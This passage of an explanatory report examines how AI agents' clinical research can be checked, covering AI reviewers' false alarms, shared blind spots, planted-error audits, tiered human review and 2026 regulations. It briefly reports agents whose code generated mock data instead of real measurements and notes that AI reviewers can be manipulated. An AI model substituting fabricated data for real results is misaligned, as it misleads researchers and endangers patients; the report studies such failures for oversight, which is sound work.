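The table shows what happens at lower false alarm rates if the catch rate stays at 96%.

| False alarm rate | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 35% |
| 5% | 96 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% |
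| 1% | 96 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |

Improving a model's catch rate barely increases the share of its alarms that are correct. At a false alarm rate of 20%, raising the catch rate from 96% to 99% adds less than one percentage point. Developers who report only catch rates therefore leave out the false alarm rate, which matters most to the people who have to read the alarms.

How often a model raises a false alarm depends heavily on the question. Shin and colleagues' program compared references with PubMed and wrongly flagged only three of 208 sound ones. King and Worthington tested their fact checker on 258 true statements and 258 that they had altered to mean the opposite. According to 新智元, it flagged every altered statement and none of the true ones. In both cases, the model compared one statement with one source. Liu and colleagues' agent had the more open task of finding cancer registry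 results that another reasonable analysis could change, and experts rejected nine of the ten flags they reviewed.

False alarms add up when a model answers many narrow questions. If it answers 14 about a sound paper, with a 2% false alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25% (assuming the answers are independent). To keep that chance at 5%, the rate for each question would have to be below 0.4%. But an alarm on a narrow question is usually quick to check. For example, someone can open section 5 and see whether it contains the robustness checks.

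Even if only one alarm in three is right, AI screening can save a lot of work. Checking 276 alarms at half an hour each takes 138 hours, while reading all 1,000 papers at the BMJ reviewers' pace would take almost 1,900 hours. Flaws are also more common in the papers the reviewer checks, since 35% of flagged papers have one, compared with 10% of all papers. The earlier experiments on visual search suggest that this should help the reviewer find them.

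People may get used to dismissing alarms. If they dismiss a quarter of the correct ones, screening and human review together catch 72 of the 100 flawed papers instead of 96.

Papers without an alarm are fairly safe in this example, since only four of the 724 have a serious flaw. But this applies only to the kinds of flaw the model can detect.

### Errors outside the paper and shared blind spots

Rust and colleagues' models reviewed manuscripts, so they caught only errors that a reader could find in the text. Many of the errors that AI agents make in clinical studies are visible only in the code. If an agent's study contains ten errors and four are visible in the paper, a model that catches 96% of the errors visible in the paper would find about 38% of the total.

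Selective reporting causes the same problem. To detect it in Miao and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewer would have needed the list of the other 99 models, not just the summary of the chosen one.

With the code and the log, a reviewing model can find these errors, but it may still miss the same ones as the model that wrote the code. People chose the errors in the planted-error tests, so those errors may not be ones that language models tend to make or overlook. The errors left in an agent's work are ones the agent has already missed.

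Suppose there are 100 kinds of coding mistake and a model can detect 90 of them. An agent built on that model checks its own script and fixes everything it detects, which leaves ten mistakes, one of each remaining kind. A second copy of the model would find none of them, although it would score 90% on a test with one planted mistake of every kind. A model from another family might also miss ten kinds. It would find about nine of the script's ten mistakes if its blind spots were unrelated to the first model's, but only five if the two models shared half their blind spots.

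Real models are less consistent than this, so a second copy would usually find something the first missed. But repeated runs can share errors, as when the Moorfields runs all lost the same 184 eyes, and so can different models, as when the four models all misclassified the same trial. King and Worthington chose a judge from another developer so that it would not be judging its own developer's work. They also had Claude and GPT models swap the roles of reviewer and judge, and 新智元 reports that AI reviews won over 90% of these comparisons whichever model judged. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, but it doesn't show whether the two model families miss the same errors.

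A team can measure how often two models miss the same errors by planting 100 errors and recording which ones each model misses. If each model misses ten, they should have about one miss in common by chance. If they have five in common, the second model catches only half of the errors the first one misses, which makes it a much weaker check than its 90% catch rate suggests.

AI reviewers can also be manipulated, as Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports.

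### Setting up an AI review

The evidence favors a reviewing model from a different family than the agent's. If Claude wrote the code, a GPT or Gemini model should review it. The reviewer should get the analysis plan, every script, the complete run log and a way to query the patient data. If the records can't leave the hospital's system, the review should run inside it. The reviewer should not see the agent's summary until it has finished its review, since a fluent explanation of a wrong result could mislead it too. Like the agent, it should have no access to the outcomes of held-out patients.

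The reviewer also needs specific questions. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, proposed using models to check manuscripts for critical problems instead of having them write full reviews, which they feared would encourage irresponsible use and manipulation. For the study of drugs A and B, the questions might be:

- Which lines of code handle a blank admission field, and what value do they put there?
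- How many patients are exactly at each limit in the plan, and does the code keep them?
- Which variables are in the Cox model but not in the plan, or in the plan but not in the model?
- Does any patient number appear in both the analysis group and the held-out group?
- How many models did the agent fit, and how many does the paper report?

For every answer, including "no problem", the model should quote the line of code and give the count. A short program can confirm that the line exists and repeat the count. The last question can be open-ended, such as "What else could change the main result?", because a list covers only the mistakes someone thought of. The team should expect more false alarms from that question and keep its answers separate.

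Before relying on an AI reviewer, the team should test it on the kind of study the team runs, using copies of a script with and without planted errors. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model catches 19 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If it flags 4 of 20 error-free scripts, its false alarm rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

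A person then checks each possible error the AI flags, partly because most flags may be false and partly because someone has to decide whether a real error matters for the medical conclusion. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who has studied AI assistance for human reviewers on roughly 20,000 reviews, has a similar view. He thinks AI is useful for finding errors and gaps but limited in judging the relative significance of research (Stanford University, 2026).

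When the model reports a possible error, the person should test it on the data, not just judge whether the model's argument sounds right. Suppose the model reports that a line of code turns blank admission fields into "no admission". The person counts the blanks, finds 250 among patients on drug A and none among those on drug B, and sees from the records that these 250 patients moved away. When the person changes the script to end follow-up when a patient leaves and reruns it, the hazard ratio goes from 0.75 to 1.0.

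## Deciding how much review each result needs and who answers for it

Tracing one suspicious line of code back to 250 patient records is worthwhile for the main result of a drug study, but a team whose agent produces hundreds of results can't do that for each one. To decide which results need human review, the team has to know how often its pipeline makes serious errors and what share of those errors its reviewers catch. It can measure both before relying on the pipeline.

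### Questions with known answers

Running an agent on one study 27 times, as the Moorfields researchers did, is a good way to learn how it goes wrong, but estimating an error rate requires many different questions. *VERITAS* describes a system of agents for medical imaging research and a test of it on 64 hypotheses, half about heart scans from 150 people and half about brain scans from 501 tumor patients. The agents choose the patients, outline the heart or tumor on each scan, measure it, write the statistical code and answer yes, no or inconclusive. The developers had calculated the right answers from reference outlines and patient data, and an expert had checked them.

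Five of the hypotheses were untestable with the available data, and the version of the system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognized all five. It tested each of the other 59 ten times, and its most common verdict was correct for 48 (81.4%). With only 59 hypotheses, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The right answer was yes for 37 of the 59 questions, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 63%. For the five hardest questions, which needed models with several variables, the right answer was always yes. Single models without the team of agents gave up to 92% correct verdicts on those five, but none of their runs produced statistics that led to the right conclusion. The full system's statistics did so in 16% of runs. Scoring only the verdicts would have made the single models look nearly ready for the hardest work. A known-answer test therefore has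 to score the statistics as well as the verdict, and at every level of difficulty it has to include questions whose right answer is no.

The developers scored the statistics with a fixed rule so that no agent could argue for its own result. A significant result in the predicted direction supports the hypothesis. A result that is not significant counts against it only if the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Otherwise, the study was too small to settle the question. One study compared 13 patients who had a certain genetic change with 86 who didn't, and its chance of detecting such an effect was only 38%. A test of drug A on the 500 held-out patients had only about a 19% chance of detecting the drug's benefit, so it could not refute that benefit.

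The developers also scanned the agents' code for shortcuts. In 3.6% of cases with GPT-5.2, and 10.9% with smaller models that a hospital could run itself, the code generated mock data instead of using the real measurements. A reviewer can search the code for mock data in seconds, but is unlikely to do so without having seen this problem before.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) tested how errors increase with task difficulty. Its system, data-to-paper, used versions of ChatGPT that are now long out of date. The system had to repeat a published study that compared several machine-learning models with simple formulas for deciding how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. Nine of its ten papers contained errors. When the researchers kept almost the same goal but asked for fewer models, only one or two in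 ten papers contained errors. In a simpler study of a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit, all ten papers had the right analysis, though two misinterpreted it.

Newer models would make fewer errors on both tasks, but the gap between easy and hard tasks is the more lasting result. A team that tests its agent on simple counts and then uses it for survival models will greatly underestimate the error rate. Frisch and colleagues' test has this limit. They report that the agent's estimates for all six conditions nearly matched those from conventional programming on the same insurance claims. This is good evidence for using the platform to estimate how common a disease is, with people approving the main steps, but poor evidence for using it to compare two drugs.

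Ifargan and colleagues also found that two or three one-sentence human comments per run, usually made while the agent was writing code, were enough to produce accurate papers on the difficult task. But they list only three such papers, and three successes in a row would happen one time in eight even if the comments worked only half the time. The commenters presumably also knew the published result, so they had a better idea of what to look for than someone running a new study.

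A hospital team can build a test from its own records. It can start with past studies that a second analyst has already reprogrammed, preferably unpublished ones that won't be in the language model's training data. It can shuffle the drug labels among the patients to create a question where the answer is no, then add invented admissions to one group until the two rates have a known ratio, which creates a question where the answer is yes. Shuffling also spreads any blank fields evenly between the groups, which hides errors like the one in the drug A study, so the team should plant errors in the data as well. For example, deleting the admission fields of some patients in one group would test directly for the drug A error.

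The test should use the same prompts as the real work, because Ifargan and colleagues found that vaguer goals and data descriptions can lead to more errors. The team has to repeat the test whenever the model or the software around it changes.

### Ratings of quality

Some developers instead measure how good their agent's work looks. Wu and colleagues tested the Medical AI Scientist, the system that goes from idea to manuscript, on 171 cases. AI models and three experts rated its ideas for novelty, maturity, ethics, generalizability, usefulness and interpretability. The experts gave its ideas about 4.4 out of 5 for technical innovation, more than they gave those from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten other experts compared its manuscripts with papers from medical imaging conferences and found them competitive. One manuscript passed peer review at a conference on AI scientists.

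None of these ratings involved comparing a finding with a known answer, so a false idea could still be rated novel, ethical and useful. Wu and colleagues also measured how often the system's experiments ran successfully the first time, but a script with a silent error can run successfully too. The invented paper on drug A might well have received high marks for its clear question and fluent discussion, even though the drug's apparent benefit was false. High ratings are a reason to test a system further, but they don't justify reviewing its findings less.

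### How many errors remain after review

With an error rate and a catch rate, a team can estimate what gets through:

share of analyses still wrong = share wrong before review × (1 − catch rate)

If 10% of analyses contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 30% of those errors, about what the BMJ's human reviewers caught, 7% of the analyses are still wrong after review. If the reviewer catches 90%, as the better AI models do with planted errors, 1% are still wrong.

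If both review every analysis and their misses are independent, 10% × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.7%, of analyses are still wrong. If the first reviewer catches only errors that the second would catch anyway, 1% are still wrong and the first review adds nothing. The remaining error rate could also be lower than 0.7% if the first reviewer is good at catching the errors the second one misses. For example, a clinician may know that patients on one drug tend to transfer to another clinic, which the code doesn't show. This is a good reason to give a person questions that need medical knowledge instead of the same checklist as the model.

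The formula assumes that the team corrects every error it catches and introduces no new ones. If the reviewer who catches 90% of errors also wrongly flags 180 of 900 sound analyses, and the team wrongly "fixes" one in 20 of those, it adds nine new errors to the ten that the reviewer missed.

### Auditing the reviewers

A team can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding analyses with planted errors to their normal work. Someone outside the review group chooses the errors and keeps a list so that none can end up in a published result. The reviewers know that audits happen but not when. They should get the same files and the same amount of time as usual, because a catch rate measured without time pressure is weak evidence of how well they review when they have a backlog.

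If reviewers catch 54 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%. If 10% of analyses contain errors, between 0.5% and 2% would still be wrong after review.

The average can also hide a low catch rate for one kind of error. If the 60 errors include ten of each of six kinds, and all six misses are wrong cohort boundaries, the reviewers caught only four of the ten boundary errors. The team then needs an automated count of patients at each boundary more than it needs another reviewer.

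Two reviewers who work separately can give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain undetected. If a person finds 12 errors in a set of analyses, an AI model finds 30, and 10 errors are found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 30 / 10, or 36. Together they found 32 different errors, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times. The estimate assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the other. If some errors are hard for both to find, more than four remain.

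Reviewers can also estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of finished results. If they find no errors in 100 results, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would have no errors about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above about 1% with the same confidence, they would have to check about 300 results and find no errors.

Even this assumes that the check catches every error. If 10% of the results were wrong, a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors would also have about a one in 20 chance of finding none. Having a second analyst reprogram a small sample of results from the raw data can therefore be more informative than having someone skim a large one.

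### Where to spend the hours

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results. Of these, 200 are main results that could affect treatment, and 40 of those 200 contain a serious error. The other 800 are minor results with simpler analyses, and 60 of those contain a serious error. A thorough check takes ten hours per result and catches 90% of errors. Reviewers could save time by checking only the results that look uncertain, for example because repeated runs disagree. Suppose 300 results look uncertain, and they include 60% of the errors in the main results and 60% of those in the minor results.

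| What people check | Hours | Errors left in main results | Errors left in minor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 4 | 6 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 36 | 55 |
| All main results | 2,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Only uncertain results | 3,000 | 18 | 28 |
| All main results and a random 10% of the minor ones | 2,800 | 4 | 55 |

Checking everything takes more than five years of one person's working time. Random sampling leaves nearly all of the errors uncorrected, but it is the best way to learn how common they are. Among the plans that take less time, checking only uncertain results removes the most errors per hour of review, but this counts minor errors the same as major ones, and they usually matter less. The last plan is the best of the five for most teams because it protects the results that could affect treatment, and its sample of 80 minor results would show if their error rate had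 risen.

The cost of finding each error is

hours per error found = hours per check / (share wrong × catch rate).

Reviewing the main results takes 10 / (0.2 × 0.9), or about 56 hours, per error caught. For the minor results, it takes about 148 hours. If better agents cut the error rate of the main results from 20% to 2%, review would take about 560 hours per error caught. Whether that much review is still worthwhile depends on the harm an error can do. It probably is for a drug that thousands of people take, but not for a table of average ages.

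Thorough checking uses up much of the time agents save, but not all of it. If a result takes a programmer 20 hours, a saving of 80% to 90%, like the one Frisch and colleagues report, cuts that to two to four hours. Ten hours of checking brings the total to 12 to 14 hours, which still saves at least 30%. The saving is larger if the programmer's work would also have needed checking.

Experts at a January 2026 meeting on late-stage trials also favored tiered review, according to Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*. They concluded that reviewing every AI output "is not feasible at scale". They classed drafting and summarizing as low risk, and analyses that inform how a trial runs as intermediate. The high-risk tier, which needed rigorous validation, covered anything that directly affects a trial's endpoints, a conclusion about cause and effect, or a decision about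 patients. The comparison of drugs A and B would belong in that tier.

The participants worried as much about too much checking as about too little, because hospitals and companies often delay harmless tools by treating them like dangerous ones. That complaint is fair, but even summarizing can be risky. A summary is low risk when a person reads it next to its source, but it can change every later number if another agent uses it to build a cohort. A team should therefore assign review tiers by what depends on an output, not by the type of task. By that standard, the drug study's rule for blank fields belongs in the top tier, even though it is one line of data cleaning.

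Participants at the meeting also proposed supervisory AI agents to monitor the main ones, but warned that these add complexity and need their own research. One early result is not encouraging. When the developers of VERITAS removed the critic agent from the version with smaller models, the share of correct verdicts rose from 71.4% to 73.2%, while the share of correct statistical conclusions fell from 63.4% to 60.8%. That critic may have been too weak or too similar to the agents it supervised, so a reviewing model from a different family could still do better.

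### Passing on only the uncertain cases

The best test of sending only uncertain cases to people comes from diagnosis, not research. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built an agent that a hospital can run on its own computers. The agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and chose a diagnosis, using records of 551 real hospital patients who each had one of seven conditions. The researchers ran the agent five times per patient and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. Cases with a similarity score of at least 0.90 stayed with the agent, and the rest went to a clinician.

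The agent kept 272 cases (49.4%) and got 98.9% of them right, with three errors. The 279 cases it referred to clinicians contained the other 49 errors and 230 correct diagnoses. Clinicians would therefore see about half the cases and nearly all the errors, but more than four in five of the diagnoses they checked would be correct.

The researchers simulated this division of work, so no clinician reviewed the cases. Passing on the right cases helps only if clinicians are good at finding the errors in them. If clinicians caught 90% of the 49 errors passed to them, about eight of the 551 diagnoses would still be wrong, including the three the agent kept. If they caught 30%, about 37 would be wrong.

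Agreement between runs was a better warning sign than the model's confidence. When the researchers withheld the patients' initial history, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement also fell sharply. The probability the model assigned to its answers changed much less, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy fell.

More runs made the method safer. With three runs per case, the agent kept seven wrong diagnoses; with five, it kept three; and with ten, it kept one. But five runs took about five times as much computing as one.

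The threshold does not carry over to other settings. On a harder set of published case reports, the best result was 89.9% accuracy on the 32.0% of cases the agent kept, so about one in ten of the diagnoses that no person would check was wrong. Even replacing the program that measures similarity changed how many cases the agent kept at a given threshold. A team would have to set its own threshold using cases with known answers, then test it on different ones.

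Some of the remaining errors were stable. In one case of high blood calcium, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient had an overactive parathyroid gland. Repeating the run doesn't expose this kind of mistake. (Others were arguably faults in the answer key, for example when the agent's diagnosis agreed with the radiology report but no billing code existed for it.)

Errors that repeat across runs are a bigger problem in research than in diagnosis. A rule that accepts results when runs agree would have passed the six Moorfields runs that all lost the same 184 eyes. In diagnosis, the agent also makes a fresh judgment about each patient, while one wrong line in a research script affects the whole cohort. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to check a result, but agreement doesn't justify skipping the check, especially for a main result.

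The difficulty of a task can also be a useful warning. Ifargan and colleagues noticed that data-to-paper needed more rounds of coding as the task became more complex. A team could have a person review any analysis that needed unusually many rounds. The log already contains the count, so this would require no extra tracking, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors it would find.

### The rules in December 2026

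The most detailed rules come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though they are not binding. Its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) describes how a company should show that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The draft covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. It excludes drug discovery, and also tasks such as drafting a submission if they don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. A university team that only wants to publish its comparison of drugs A and B is not covered, but a drug company that submits the same comparison to the FDA as evidence probably would be.

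The company first defines the question and what the AI will do, then assesses the risk. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In the FDA's first example, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the separate measurement lowers the risk to medium.

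The FDA wants stronger evidence when the risk is higher. It asks for test data independent of the data used to build the model, and for confidence intervals on all performance estimates. If a person works with the model, the company should evaluate the human-AI team and not just the model. Of all the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring evidence that human review works. A company would have to show how often the agent and a statistician together got the right answer, not just that the statistician approved each result. But the FDA doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it doesn't mention planted errors.

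Much of the draft also fits agents badly. It calls for a description of a model's training data and settings, which is reasonable for a risk model that a company trained itself. But a company that uses Claude or GPT to write statistical code can't provide those details, so it would have to rely mostly on tests of the results.

A US government database still lists the FDA's guidance as a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared. Changes in leadership may have slowed the work. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer by July. Tala Fakhouri, listed as a contact on the draft, told her that the leadership structure for FDA-wide AI efforts was unclear. In November, the FDA (2026) still called a regulatory framework a key priority, though its website now uses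 the term "super intelligence" for AI.

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for using AI to develop medicines. The EMA describes them as broad guidance that will support more specific rules later, and the law firm McGuireWoods points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they are not formal industry guidance. According to a summary by Becaris Publishing, the principles call for developers to assess the complete system, including how people and AI interact, and to keep traceable records of data sources and analytical decisions. Both practices would help a reviewer, but a company can adopt them without measuring what its reviewers miss.

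Most AI used in developing medicines will also fall outside the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). European companies therefore can't expect those requirements to determine how much human review a clinical analysis needs.

The main international standard for clinical trials is ICH E6(R3), the good clinical practice guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in January 2025. Under it, the company or institution that runs a trial remains responsible for the results even if a contractor does the work. That organization must also document its quality control of statistical programming, with more effort where the risk to patients or results is greater. A record that someone checked the code satisfies this requirement better than a signature alone, but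 it isn't evidence that the person would have noticed a mistake. The standard covers only trials, so it would not apply to a study of existing records like the one on drugs A and B.

For trials of medical devices that contain AI, DIA Global Forum's *Risk-Based Monitoring for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes European and American recommendations that people oversee the critical risks and adjust how closely they monitor a trial as new data arrive. The people in charge must be able to understand the AI's output and intervene, but a supervisor with full authority to stop a system may still not recognize when it is wrong.

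Journals mostly regulate who is responsible for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work's accuracy and integrity. Agents4Science experimented with the opposite rule and required an AI system as first author. The committee also requires authors to disclose how they used AI, review what it produced and answer for all of it. It does not ask them how they reviewed the output, how long the review took or how many errors such a review usually finds.

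### Who signs, and for what

All of these rules leave responsibility with people or the organization that employs them. That is sensible, since nobody can discipline an agent or ask it years later why it left out 184 eyes. But being responsible for a result doesn't make anyone better at spotting its errors. A professor who signs 40 AI-assisted papers a year is accountable for all of them but may not have read the code for any.

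Teams can make a sign-off more informative by splitting it among reviewers. One person answers for the cohort, another for the statistical model and a third for the medical interpretation, and each records what they opened and what they did with it. The lead researcher then answers for whether those checks were enough. Without this division, a clinician may assume the statistician has looked at how the code treats blank fields, while the statistician assumes the clinician knows why they are blank.

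The published record for the study of drugs A and B could state that a second analyst spent 14 hours reprogramming the cohort and the main Cox model from the raw data. It could also state that a clinician checked 50 patients whose admission fields were blank, that the hospital's reviewers caught 54 of 60 planted errors in their last audit, and that nobody checked the 30 secondary results by hand. A doctor reading the paper would then know that the main hazard ratio deserves far more trust than the secondary results.
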